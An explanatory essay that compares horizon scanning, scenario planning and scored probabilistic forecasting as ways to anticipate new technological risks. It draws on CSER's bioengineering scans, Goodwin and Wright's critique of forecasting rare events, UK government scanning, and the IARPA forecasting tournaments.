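# Horizon scanning and probabilistic forecasting as ways to anticipate new technological risks

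## Horizon scans, scenarios and forecasting questions

Horizon scanning and probabilistic forecasting are two families of methods for anticipating new risks, including those from new technologies. In a horizon scan, a group carries out a structured search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are still poorly recognised. The group then lists the possible developments it found, called issues, and describes each in about a paragraph. Probabilistic forecasting starts from a precisely worded question about the future. Forecasters answer with a probability, which someone later checks against what happened.

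Horizon scanners and forecasters differ over how to notice a technological risk that has no precedent. Scanners put most of their effort into thinking of the danger, while forecasters put most of theirs into estimating it. An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down by counting past fires, but a technology that barely exists has no past disasters to count. Someone has to think of the danger before anyone can estimate it, and even then there is no record to show how seriously to take it.

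Waiting for a record to build up can delay action until a technology is hard to change. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025), which covers military uses of AI to enhance soldiers, cites the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is that people cannot foresee why they would need to change a technology while it is young and easy to change, and by the time they can, change has become slow and expensive.

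### A scan, step by step

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge has run horizon scans since 2017, using a procedure borrowed from conservation biologists. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes a good example in enough detail for others to copy.

A horizon scan begins with scoping, when the organisers decide what they want to know, how wide a field to cover, how far ahead to look, and who will take part and read the result. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, mention a US Forest Service project whose staff began with "natural resources and the environment", found in a pilot search that this was far too broad, and narrowed it to forests. The scope limits which issues a scan can find. Kemp and colleagues used a wider definition of bioengineering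 than CSER's previous scan had, and two of their final twenty issues would have fallen outside the old one.

The organisers then collect candidate issues. Kemp and colleagues recruited 38 people from 13 countries and asked each for two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact". They also asked for issues of a particular breadth. Very broad topics tend to outscore narrow ones because they contain many narrower topics, but they are already well known and too general to act on. For the earlier scan, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, sent participants one topic framed at five levels. The broadest was "dual-use research", meaning research that can be used for good or harm, and the narrowest was a single symposium on one type of it. They wanted issues at the middle level, which in this example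 was changes in the regulation of that type of research. Hereth and colleagues likewise told their participants not to submit a general topic such as "artificial general intelligence".

After merging duplicates, the organisers of the 2020 scan had 83 issues. Each participant privately gave every issue a different score from 0 to 1,000 for suitability, a blend of plausibility, novelty and impact, and marked whether they had heard of it before. Because some people score more generously or spread their marks more widely than others, the organisers converted each score to a z-score by subtracting that participant's average and dividing by that participant's standard deviation. For example, an 850 from someone with an average of 700 and a standard deviation of 100 becomes 1.5, as does a 700 from someone with an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 200. The organisers then averaged the z-scores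 for each issue and kept the top 41 issues.

Before the workshop, at least two participants per issue researched it further as "cynics". Twenty-five of the 38 participants then met in Cambridge in October 2019 and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. Whoever had proposed an issue kept quiet until three others had spoken. The organisers had also secretly appointed four devil's advocates, two to propose more speculative issues at the start and two to argue against the prevailing view. After each discussion, everyone anonymously scored the issue again, and the 20 issues with the highest average z-scores made the final list. Kemp and colleagues published the list unranked to avoid suggesting false precision, and grouped the issues into those most relevant within five years, in five to ten years, and later.

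Eleven of the final twenty had been outside the top twenty in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation shifted people's views, but it doesn't show that the new scores were more accurate. Some of the change may also reflect who attended, since a third of the original panel was absent from the workshop.

An unlikely catastrophe and a likely nuisance can also receive the same blended score, which cannot be converted back into a probability. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring the three criteria separately but judged that the extra work for participants would bring little benefit. They considered asking for uncertainty estimates too, but dropped the idea because experts are bad at judging their own uncertainty.

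CSER calls all of this exploratory scanning, in which people look for the first signals of something new. A signal is an observable event or measurement that would show a possible development to be under way, such as an early paper on an unfamiliar technique. Issue-centred scanning starts from an issue that has already been identified, and the scanners look for further signals that it is, or isn't, emerging. Software helps a great deal with issue-centred scanning because the scanners know which words to search for. They may not know this for a novel issue, and Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland see an advantage in human searchers, who can find material before anyone knows the keywords for it.

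### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Scans of this type are a form of structured expert elicitation, which uses fixed procedures to collect and combine experts' judgements. The best-known procedure is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a set of questions separately. A facilitator then sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, anyone whose answer is an outlier has to justify it, and everyone answers again. This continues for two or more rounds in the hope that the panel converges. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from swaying the others.

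The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a more recent descendant. Participants research the question and give a private estimate, then talk to one another directly, then give a second private estimate. They don't have to agree, and the organisers combine their second estimates arithmetically. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

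The guide illustrates the method with an exercise in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one put the figure at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. This is only one example, and it comes from advocates of the method, but it shows how much one outlier can distort a small group's average and why it helps to have people explain their estimates before the final count.

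Hemming and colleagues ask each expert for the lowest plausible probability of a single event, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. For a quantity, such as the starfish density, the experts also state how confident they are that the true value lies between their bounds. The organisers then widen or narrow each range so that all have the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 10, her lower bound is 6 and she is 60% sure of her range, her lower bound at 80% confidence becomes 10 − (10 − 6) × 80/60, or about 4.7.

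So elicitation lies between the two families. The IDEA protocol came out of Australian biosecurity work, and its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, where every answer was a probability. CSER uses the protocol for its scans but mostly limits numbers to estimating when an issue might emerge and rating how much priority further research on it deserves. A reader who sees "IDEA protocol" in a methods section therefore cannot assume that anyone stated a probability. Even when experts do state probabilities, the organisers often cannot check them, because they turned to experts for lack of data. Hemming and colleagues suggest testing the experts on questions with known answers.

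### Scenarios

A scenario is a detailed story of how the future could go, offered as plausible rather than as a prediction. Scenario writers usually begin with drivers, the forces that shape a field, such as the price of a technique or the strictness of regulation. They sort the drivers by importance and uncertainty. Important drivers whose course is fairly predictable go into every story. In one common version, the writers pick two drivers that are both important and uncertain and combine their possible outcomes.

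A group writing scenarios about machines that print DNA might consider whether the machines become cheap and whether governments enforce checks on what customers print. This gives four combinations, and the group writes a story for each. It can then work backwards from the end of a story to the steps that would have to come before it, and list signals to watch for.

Detail makes a scenario vivid and useful for planning, but also less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

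### A forecasting question

A forecaster needs a resolvable question, with a deadline and a rule that settles whether the answer was yes or no. Questions that look simple can be ambiguous. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless-taxi company. Expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the online forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively how it came out. "When will the United States collapse?" fails this test. Metaculus prefers to ask what score the country will get in a named report on political freedom for 2050.

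Besides the wording, the question's writer provides neutral background, the exact conditions for a yes, and the sources that will determine the answer. The question normally also has a closing date, set before the outcome is likely to be known, after which nobody can change a forecast.

A forecasting question can have clear rules and still fail to capture what its writers wanted to know. In *types of specification problems in forecasting*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the confirmation never came, so the question resolved as "no". Questions about AI are especially prone to this kind of problem because terms like "AGI" have many meanings, as *Best practices for question writing* warns.

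Once the question is open, forecasters enter their probabilities and update them as news comes in. Many begin with a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases, and adjust it for the specifics of the current case. The organisers then combine the individual forecasts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes how this worked for the team that won IARPA's 2011–2015 tournament. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

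The team averaged its volunteers' forecasts and then "extremized" the average, pushing it away from 50%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, so the average is too close to 50%. One simple way to extremize is to square the odds. An average of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%.

### How forecasters are scored

When the question resolves, the forecaster gets a score. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, where lower is better. For each possible outcome, the difference between the forecaster's probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) is squared, and the squares are added up.

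A forecast of 80% for "yes" leaves 20% for "no". If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32, the figure Kokotajlo gives. Many writers count only the "yes" term, which halves every number here, so scores from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies use the same version.

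The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The same 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | happens | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 80% | does not happen | 1.28 | 1.61 |
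| 99% | does not happen | 1.96 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | does not happen | 2.00 | 6.91 |

The two scores diverge in the lower rows. A Brier score cannot exceed 2, so a forecaster who was wrong at 99.9% does hardly worse than one who was wrong at 99%. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. The choice of score therefore makes little difference for everyday questions but a large difference for very unlikely events.

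Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. For the Brier score, if she believes q and states p, her expected score is 2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)². Her choice of p affects only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, someone who believed 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for stating 80% and only 0.20 for stating 100%.

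A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a sensible 80% forecast fails one time in five. Many forecasts together show calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Her average Brier score is 0.42. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who always says either 93% or 7% averages a better score of about 0.13.

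### Three kinds of ignorance

How much these methods help depends on what people don't know. The easiest case is a named event with a known base rate. If a type of rocket has flown 200 times and failed 4 times, a forecaster asked about the next launch starts from a 2% chance of failure and adjusts, though her estimate may still be wrong.

A named event without a base rate is harder to forecast. Kemp and colleagues' list includes the malicious use of advanced neurochemistry, for instance by a government that doses its population to make it more submissive. A carefully defined question about that could be resolved, but it is hard to decide which past cases to count. A forecaster could include every use of chemical weapons by a state, or only incidents like the one in 2002 when Russian forces pumped a sedating gas into a Moscow theatre. Each choice gives a different starting probability, and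 the historical record doesn't show which is right. The forecaster can still give a probability, which can still be scored with a proper scoring rule once the question resolves. Tournaments offer limited guidance because IARPA's organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, and most of their questions had deadlines less than a year away.

Nobody can write a forecasting question about a specific risk that has not yet been described. The closest a forecaster can get is to estimate the chance of a disaster from some cause not on the current list. That estimate might help a government decide how much to keep in reserve, but not what to look for.

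Exploratory scans aim to fill this gap, but they cover less of it than the phrase "unknown risks" suggests, because participants can only submit issues they have already come across or thought of. In the 2020 scan, an average of 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list. The scan therefore mostly brought issues that specialists knew about to the attention of policy-makers and other readers who might not have known about them. This is useful, and easier than discovering issues nobody has thought of.

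## The case for scanning and scenarios

People who favour horizon scans and scenarios usually say that they aren't trying to predict anything. In its guide to scanning, CSER describes forecasting as using past and present data and trends to predict how the future might turn out. It uses "foresight" for scanning and related methods of exploring the range of possible futures. It adds that researchers have long used scanning for problems that are very uncertain or that need several disciplines to work together.

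On this view, forecasters can be precise only when they have a resolvable question, and a risk without precedent may lack a name, a clear resolution rule or a base rate. A programme made up only of resolvable questions will therefore be most informative about familiar risks and omit the ones that would surprise people most.

Scoring the forecasts doesn't reveal this gap. Suppose a health ministry commissions probabilities on 200 questions about biotechnology, and the forecasters turn out to be perfectly calibrated. Then a disaster happens that none of the questions covered. The ministry had no warning, but no forecaster's score gets worse, because forecasters are scored only on the questions they were asked.

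Another complaint is that a question about a single named danger leaves out most of what causes a disaster. Nathaniel Cooke argues in an essay that forecasters and the communities around them think about risk along "idiosyncratic and limited lines". Disaster researchers separate the hazard, such as an earthquake, from people's exposure to it, their vulnerability (badly built houses, for instance) and their capacity to cope. Cooke imagines a group of terrorists, driven by climate change, inequality and misinformation, who release engineered pathogens at airports. Governments bungle the response and humanity dies out. He asks whether that was "extinction from synthetic biology". A forecaster estimating the probability of such an extinction has to decide whether this case counts, but a scenario writer can describe the whole chain of causes without classifying it.

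### Why forecasting methods struggle with rare events

Two British researchers, Paul Goodwin and George Wright, have made this case in the most detail. Both were associate editors of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, so their criticism comes from inside the field.

*Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Wright and Goodwin, 2009) uses "low predictability" to mean that nobody can arrive at well-calibrated probabilities, or that nobody can measure whether the probabilities are well calibrated. An event can be very unlikely without being unpredictable in this sense. The follow-up paper, *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (Goodwin and Wright, 2010), gives the example of the UK lottery, where any one set of numbers had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of coming up. That probability is perfectly calibrated because it follows from the rules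 of the draw. Similarly, if a county had a reliable probability for a rare earthquake, it could work out how much to spend on preparing for it.

A track record does little to show whether someone forecasts rare disasters well. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters and none of them happens. If 1% was right, there was a 61% chance that none would happen. If the true figure was 3%, so that the forecaster understated every risk by a factor of three, there was still a 22% chance.

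Goodwin and Wright list six causes of poor calibration. The most obvious is a shortage of similar past cases, which gets worse as the event gets more specific. For example, forecasters have more past cases to draw on when estimating the number of terrorist attacks worldwide in a year than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. Even a long record may be out of date because the world has changed, or may happen to contain no extreme events. Forecasters can also choose the wrong statistical model, which matters a great deal for stock market crashes, or mistake a correlation for a cause.

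Human judgement is also biased. Someone who knows that each of 100 components has a 90% chance of working may stay too close to 90% when estimating the chance that all of them work. If the components fail independently, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

The last cause is frame blindness, in which people see a problem only through the habits of their own job or industry. Wright and Goodwin cite a study of Scottish textile producers who thought their main competitors were other Scottish companies, when the most serious challenge came from abroad. Of the causes, frame blindness matters most for an unnamed risk, because the producers could have forecast their Scottish rivals' sales perfectly and still missed the foreign competition.

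Goodwin and Wright then reviewed the common forecasting methods and judged that all of them have serious weaknesses when the event is rare. One such method is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.

| Method | Where it does well | Trouble with rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasting | Uses a large body of past cases without the biases of human judgement | If the data contain no extreme event, forecasters have to extrapolate |
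| Expert judgement | Weather forecasting, where experts get quick and frequent feedback | Experts get almost no feedback to learn from |
| Breaking the event into steps | People can estimate more common precursor events and multiply | The chosen steps may leave out the route the disaster takes |
| Structured analogies | Improved accuracy in studies of sales promotions and conflicts | Past cases can distract people from events unlike any of them |
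| Delphi | Beat simple averaging in 12 of 16 comparisons | Panellists could expose each other's narrow views by exchanging reasons, but most panels exchange only numbers |
| Prediction markets | Elections, Oscars and other cases with few possible outcomes | Someone must think of the event before anyone can write a contract |

The lack of feedback is probably the most serious of these problems, because it limits how much experts can improve. Goodwin and Wright describe life insurance underwriters, who might learn that they judged poorly only when a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. Insurers therefore assess trainees by how closely they agree with their seniors. In one study, experienced underwriters did little better than lay people. Experts on major nuclear accidents may get no feedback at all.

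Goodwin and Wright mostly argue why the methods should fail, and only partly test whether they do. They had no large set of rare-event forecasts to grade, and they accept that such data are hard to collect almost by definition. They also wrote before IARPA's 2011–2015 tournament produced much more evidence about what good forecasters can do with ordinary questions. But their point about prediction markets doesn't depend on forecasting data, because even skilled traders can't trade a contract that nobody has thought to write.

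### Scenario planners miss things too

Goodwin and Wright conclude that scenario planning is also "problematic" rather than recommend it. Their main evidence for this is an exercise from their own practice.

The exercise was for the residential mortgage business of a major EU bank. The bank's directors mapped the forces affecting the business and chose the two clusters that seemed most uncertain and most important. One was about older borrowers with interest-only mortgages, some of whom might lack the assets to repay the loan. The other was about whether customers would keep using mortgage brokers or start buying direct.

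The American sub-prime mortgage crisis was months away, but the directors showed no awareness of anything that could lead to it, and the bank was considering increasing its sub-prime lending. Everyone taking part worked for the bank. Scenario planners recommend inviting "remarkable people", who hold contrary views and often come from outside the organisation, but Goodwin and Wright say they don't know whether this would have led the group to consider the crisis.

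This is only one workshop, but the paper gives reasons to expect the same elsewhere. People build scenarios out of what they already believe about their business, and a detailed story can make them more confident in those beliefs. They also tend to leave out anything they can't connect causally to the present. At workshops for a UK defence company, participants sometimes proposed a meteor hitting the Earth or an invasion by extraterrestrials. The usual method excludes both because neither follows from anything happening now. Excluding the invasion seems sensible, but a large meteor strike is physically possible. Scenario writers who insist on a causal story can therefore miss real risks, much as forecasters do when they insist on a resolution rule.

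There was also little evidence that scenario planning helps organisations perform better. Goodwin and Wright found one study, but considered its responses, from 22 water companies and 25 IT consultancies, too few for even a tentative conclusion.

One recommended remedy is protection, which means limiting the damage from bad events without predicting them, while staying open to lucky ones. A firm can buy insurance, keep spare capital, and prefer investments that it can scale up or down later. Similarly, engineers make buildings strong enough to withstand an earthquake without knowing when it will happen. A big advantage of protection is that it can help against risks nobody has described, since spare capital is useful in many kinds of crisis.

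But protection costs money, and no organisation can prepare for everything. Some writers on crisis management advise firms to prepare for a varied portfolio of crises, but Wright and Goodwin point out that this literature offers no way to rank the crises or to tell whether the preparation is worth its cost. They suggest that planners brainstorm surprising events and then filter the list by "perceived likelihood and impact". This filtering requires rough probabilities, although the method's main attraction was that it did not need them.

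The other remedy is to make people challenge their own thinking. In devil's advocacy, one subgroup makes a proposal and another attacks it. In dialectical inquiry, subgroups develop opposing proposals and then debate the assumptions behind them. Goodwin and Wright would build both into existing methods. For example, a Delphi panel could include an "agent provocateur" who submits forecasts very different from everyone else's and criticises the others' reasons.

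In a 1989 experiment, participants rated both techniques above ordinary consensus discussion for the quality of the recommendations and for how well the group questioned its assumptions. Those ratings don't show whether the groups anticipated anything better. Other researchers have found that a sincere dissenter prompts a wider search for information than someone pretending to disagree, although colleagues tend to dislike the sincere dissenter.

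Wright and Goodwin also propose working backwards. Planners begin with an objective, state the best and worst results they can imagine, and then push those limits outwards until nobody can think of a plausible cause. Their example is a London taxi firm whose profits depend partly on how slow the underground trains are. A 30-minute train journey probably couldn't drop below 20 minutes in the next few years without new investment, but it could become much longer if a terrorist attack led to bag searches. The firm can then ask what might make an attack more likely and whether it could put more taxis on the road quickly. The planners still have to think of the bag searches, but this method at least makes them look for causes of an extreme result. Another study that Wright and Goodwin cite found that people think of more causes for an event when they imagine it has already happened.

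### Two scans of bioengineering

CSER's two bioengineering scans give a better idea of what scanning produces in practice. In Wintle and colleagues' 2017 scan, 27 participants from the UK and US proposed 70 issues, discussed 34 of them at a workshop and finished with 20. The larger and more international group in 2020 scored issues in much the same way.

Wintle and colleagues call this kind of prioritising "inherently subjective", and some of the group's decisions show why. Before the workshop, participants could keep issues that were about to be dropped, and they kept two. At the end, "brain–machine interfaces" scored well enough for the final list, but participants thought the topic fell outside biological engineering and voted to replace it with a slightly lower-ranked issue. This was a reasonable decision about scope, but readers of the final list would not see an issue that the group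 had rated highly.

The 2017 list included new approaches to gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to far more offspring than normal inheritance allows, so it can spread through a whole wild population. People might use one to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, at the risk of disrupting their food webs. Gene drives were already widely discussed, so the scanners concentrated on newer ways to contain them. One was the "daisy drive", whose components separate over the generations until the drive stops working. Wintle and colleagues thought that better control could make regulators more willing to permit gene drives, but that the environmental effects would remain uncertain. The entry describes a mechanism and a possible consequence but gives no probability.

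Another issue was human genome editing, including changes that children would inherit. In November 2018, a year after the scan came out, the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes (Kemp and colleagues mistakenly date this to late 2019). Wintle and colleagues had brought this risk to policy-makers' attention and warned that rules differed between countries. They hadn't discovered it, as researchers had already edited human embryos in the laboratory, and the scan cited that work.

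The 2020 list included "cloud labs", where customers order experiments over the internet and robots carry them out. Kemp and colleagues saw a security gap because the lab may never ask what an experiment is for. This entry shows how a scan can help in a way that a probability can't. A regulator who reads it could ask cloud labs how they check their customers, whatever the chance of an attack.

Kemp and colleagues also listed the design of proteins for a chosen function. Machine learning was making it easier to predict a protein's structure, and they warned that someone could use protein engineering to make more lethal agents or simplify the production of toxins. Five years later, *Horizon Scanning Report 2nd Semester of 2025*, a presentation by Bottex and Maggiore (2025) for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), included an article on dangerous AI-designed proteins that could evade biosecurity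 software. The 2020 entry identified the general danger but not this weakness in the defences. How much credit scanners should get for a partial match depends on how one scores a scan, if that is possible.

### How far the argument goes

The case for scanning is strongest for risks that nobody has described, because even skilled forecasters can't estimate the probability of something nobody has thought to ask about. It is much weaker when only the base rate is missing, or when a named risk lacks an agreed rule for resolving forecasts, which a good question writer may be able to supply.

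Forecasters can also ask broader questions. "Will an accident with an engineered organism kill more than 100 people by 2035?" covers any such accident, including ones that nobody has imagined. Goodwin and Wright's point about specific events implies that a broader question will usually have more past cases to draw on. But a government that learns the probability is 2% still won't know which laboratories or techniques to look at.

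Someone has to identify a new risk before forecasters can ask questions about it, but that doesn't require a horizon scan. A worried biologist, an insurer who notices odd claims, or a group of forecasters who spend an afternoon brainstorming could also name one. To justify scans in particular, their supporters need to show that a structured search finds the right risks more often than these simpler methods do, which the argument from unnamed risks doesn't establish.

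CSER's researchers submitted *Foresight for unknown, long-term and emerging risks, Approaches and Recommendations* as written evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. It called their methods "demonstrated to be useful" but said the researchers were still building their ability to evaluate how effective different approaches are. CSER's guide also warns that asking the wrong people the wrong question, and then writing up the results uncritically, will probably do more harm than good.

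Poor scans seem to be common in at least one field. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of ways to anticipate invasive species, criticises many studies for applying the term "horizon scanning" to near-term assessments of particular species. It adds that a survey of experts' hot topics isn't in itself a horizon scan. Such a list may still be useful, but it does little to identify risks that people haven't noticed.

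A more recent defence of foresight has a similar gap. In *Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies*, van Veen and Ortt (2026) compared case studies on subjects such as fusion energy and quantum technologies in healthcare. They argue that forecasting suits cases where the uncertainty is mostly "epistemic", meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, while methods for exploring several plausible futures can be used whatever the uncertainty. That may be true, but a group can always write scenarios, and being able to use a method doesn't show that it works. Van Veen and Ortt themselves say that every method they compared has structural limitations, and they recommend combining methods when uncertainty is high.

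### Scanning in government

Governments already use scanning, although this debate continues. EU law requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to look for emerging risks to food and feed safety, according to its *Emerging risks and horizon scanning*. *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities* (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that EFSA considered 55 topics in 2025, analysed 43 in depth and characterised 25 through structured assessments with its expert and stakeholder groups.

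The UK's experience shows that a government can set up a scanning programme and still rely mostly on its own views. In July 2013 the Government launched a cross-department programme, run from the Cabinet Office. Less than a year later, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a highly critical report. In a press notice on Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views" because its new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants. He also complained that the Government made little use of its existing Foresight Unit and hadn't even given the programme a web page. Chambers (2014), in *Select committee attacks ‘flawed’ horizon-scanning programme*, reports that the MPs also criticised poor planning and a lack of ministerial oversight.

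The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014) contains the Government's reply. Ministers accepted that outside expertise was vital and said they were already using it. More than 200 people from government, industry and academia had attended a two-day symposium, and a group on emerging technologies included the Royal Society and BP alongside 29 government organisations. The Government had also merged its two central scanning teams, and it promised a web page. But it refused to move the Government Office for Science, which housed the Foresight Unit, into the Cabinet Office. It also refused to rename the programme "futures research", as the committee wanted, saying it had spent a year promoting the existing name.

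The reply answers the charge that the programme shut outsiders out altogether. It is less clear that outsiders could change officials' views once formed, and attendance figures can't show whether they could. According to Research Professional News, Miller accused the Government in November of "serious weakness" in its response, and said it was still failing to make scanning more transparent or to include a wider range of people.

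Similar complaints came up in the Lords inquiry to which CSER gave evidence. CSER researchers led by Clarissa Rios Rojas urged the Government to make more use of foresight studies and to open them to broad participation. According to CSER's summary, their colleague SJ Beard told the committee that the National Security Risk Assessment, the Government's main exercise of this kind, looked only a short way ahead and was classified, with little outside review. In December 2021 the committee concluded that the official process was biased against unlikely but high-impact risks. CSER reports that it also recommended looking more than two years ahead. Patrick Vallance, then the Government's chief scientific adviser, had said in his own evidence, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." A peer quoted the remark in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)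 Debate* (2023).

More scanning would not have solved all of this. In written evidence on the UK Parliament website, researchers who had interviewed many civil servants said the National Security Risk Assessment made good use of horizon scanning and foresight. But they judged it unfit for purpose, because it had shown too little concern about emerging infectious diseases and had led to pandemic plans that focused too heavily on influenza.

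Wright and Goodwin discuss a related problem, "predictable surprises", a term from the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins. These are crises that decision-makers had enough information to foresee but did too little to prevent. Prevention costs money now, its benefits seem vague, and nobody gets credit for a disaster that didn't happen. Wright and Goodwin ask whether airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

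## The case for scored probabilities

No organisation can prepare for every threat, so each has to choose which ones to prepare for. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whose team won the IARPA tournament, and colleagues including the economist Ezra Karger argue that anyone who ranks threats already relies on judgements of probability. They think people should state those judgements, check them and learn from the results. They call the belief that people can gradually improve these judgements "meliorism".

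### Words that cannot be wrong

A horizon scanner might write that a new technique "could" make attacks easier, or that an accident is "plausible". The scanner will seem right if the accident happens but can't be shown wrong if it doesn't, so readers learn nothing from the outcome about how seriously to take the next warning. A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 20% either, but anyone can check a long list of such forecasts by counting whether about 20% of the events happened.

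Vague words can also mislead the people who have to act on them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who worked on the assessment, meant a chance well below half. In 1977 he was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures.

Forecasts made in words are easier to check when the words have agreed meanings. US intelligence guidelines from 2015, for example, define "likely" as 55% to 80%. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and were able to translate the verbal probabilities in 2,013 of them into numbers. Those 2,013 were very well calibrated, if a little underconfident. So analysts who write in words can be good forecasters, but nobody knows how accurate the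 other 44% of the forecasts were.

Translating forecasts into probabilities is harder when the writers didn't use standard phrases. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and asked five analysts who hadn't written them to put a probability on each. They concluded that an internal prediction market had been more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed this. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, the reports' average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on which analyst had read them. The reports scored better when the analysts reading them were good forecasters themselves. This weakens the comparison with the market but supports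 the complaint about vague language, because the five analysts interpreted the same sentences so differently.

### Hidden probabilities

Suppose a health ministry can afford to prepare for only one of two threats. One would cause $10 billion of damage and the other $100 billion, and the preparations cost the same and work equally well. If the ministry wants to prevent as much damage as possible and prepares for the smaller threat, it is acting as if that threat is more than ten times as likely as the larger one, even if nobody there has mentioned a probability.

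Scanners and scenario planners also judge how likely events are. CSER's participants included plausibility in their blended scores, and Wright and Goodwin suggested filtering surprising events partly by their perceived likelihood. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers argue in *False Dichotomy Alert* that people who would restrict a technology in case it causes a catastrophe must judge probabilities too. If they never dismissed a story as too improbable, anyone with a worst-case story, whether about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, would have a veto.

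Tetlock and colleagues separate a forecaster's accuracy from a policy-maker's decision about when to raise the alarm. In their hypothetical example, loosely based on the tournament results, a government hears of 120 possible threats, of which 20 are real. To catch 10 of the real threats, it would have to respond to about 31 false alarms with ordinary forecasters, but only 16 with the best ones. Even with better forecasters, the government would still have to decide how many more false alarms to accept in order to catch more real threats, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

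The argument that every choice contains a hidden probability has limits. A decision usually implies only a rough range of probabilities, and it may reflect what voters care about or what officials know how to prevent. General protection of the kind Wright and Goodwin discuss doesn't require a separate probability for each threat. The argument also doesn't show that a written probability will be better than an implicit one.

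That is why Tetlock and colleagues also care about track records. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They then ask whether he would have been more likely to act if he had known how accurate the briefers' past forecasts were.

### The intelligence tournaments

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as a way to learn which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. Expertise alone is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Tetlock ran a tournament for experts between 1987 and 2003, and Kokotajlo reports that all of them did worse than simple algorithms and that those who explained everything with one big idea did worst. Intelligence agencies could score their own analysts, but *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy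 is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser) found that the US agencies did not systematically do so.

IARPA's tournament gave five university-based research groups the same questions and scored their forecasts by the same rule. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Each group could recruit forecasters and combine their answers as it liked. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

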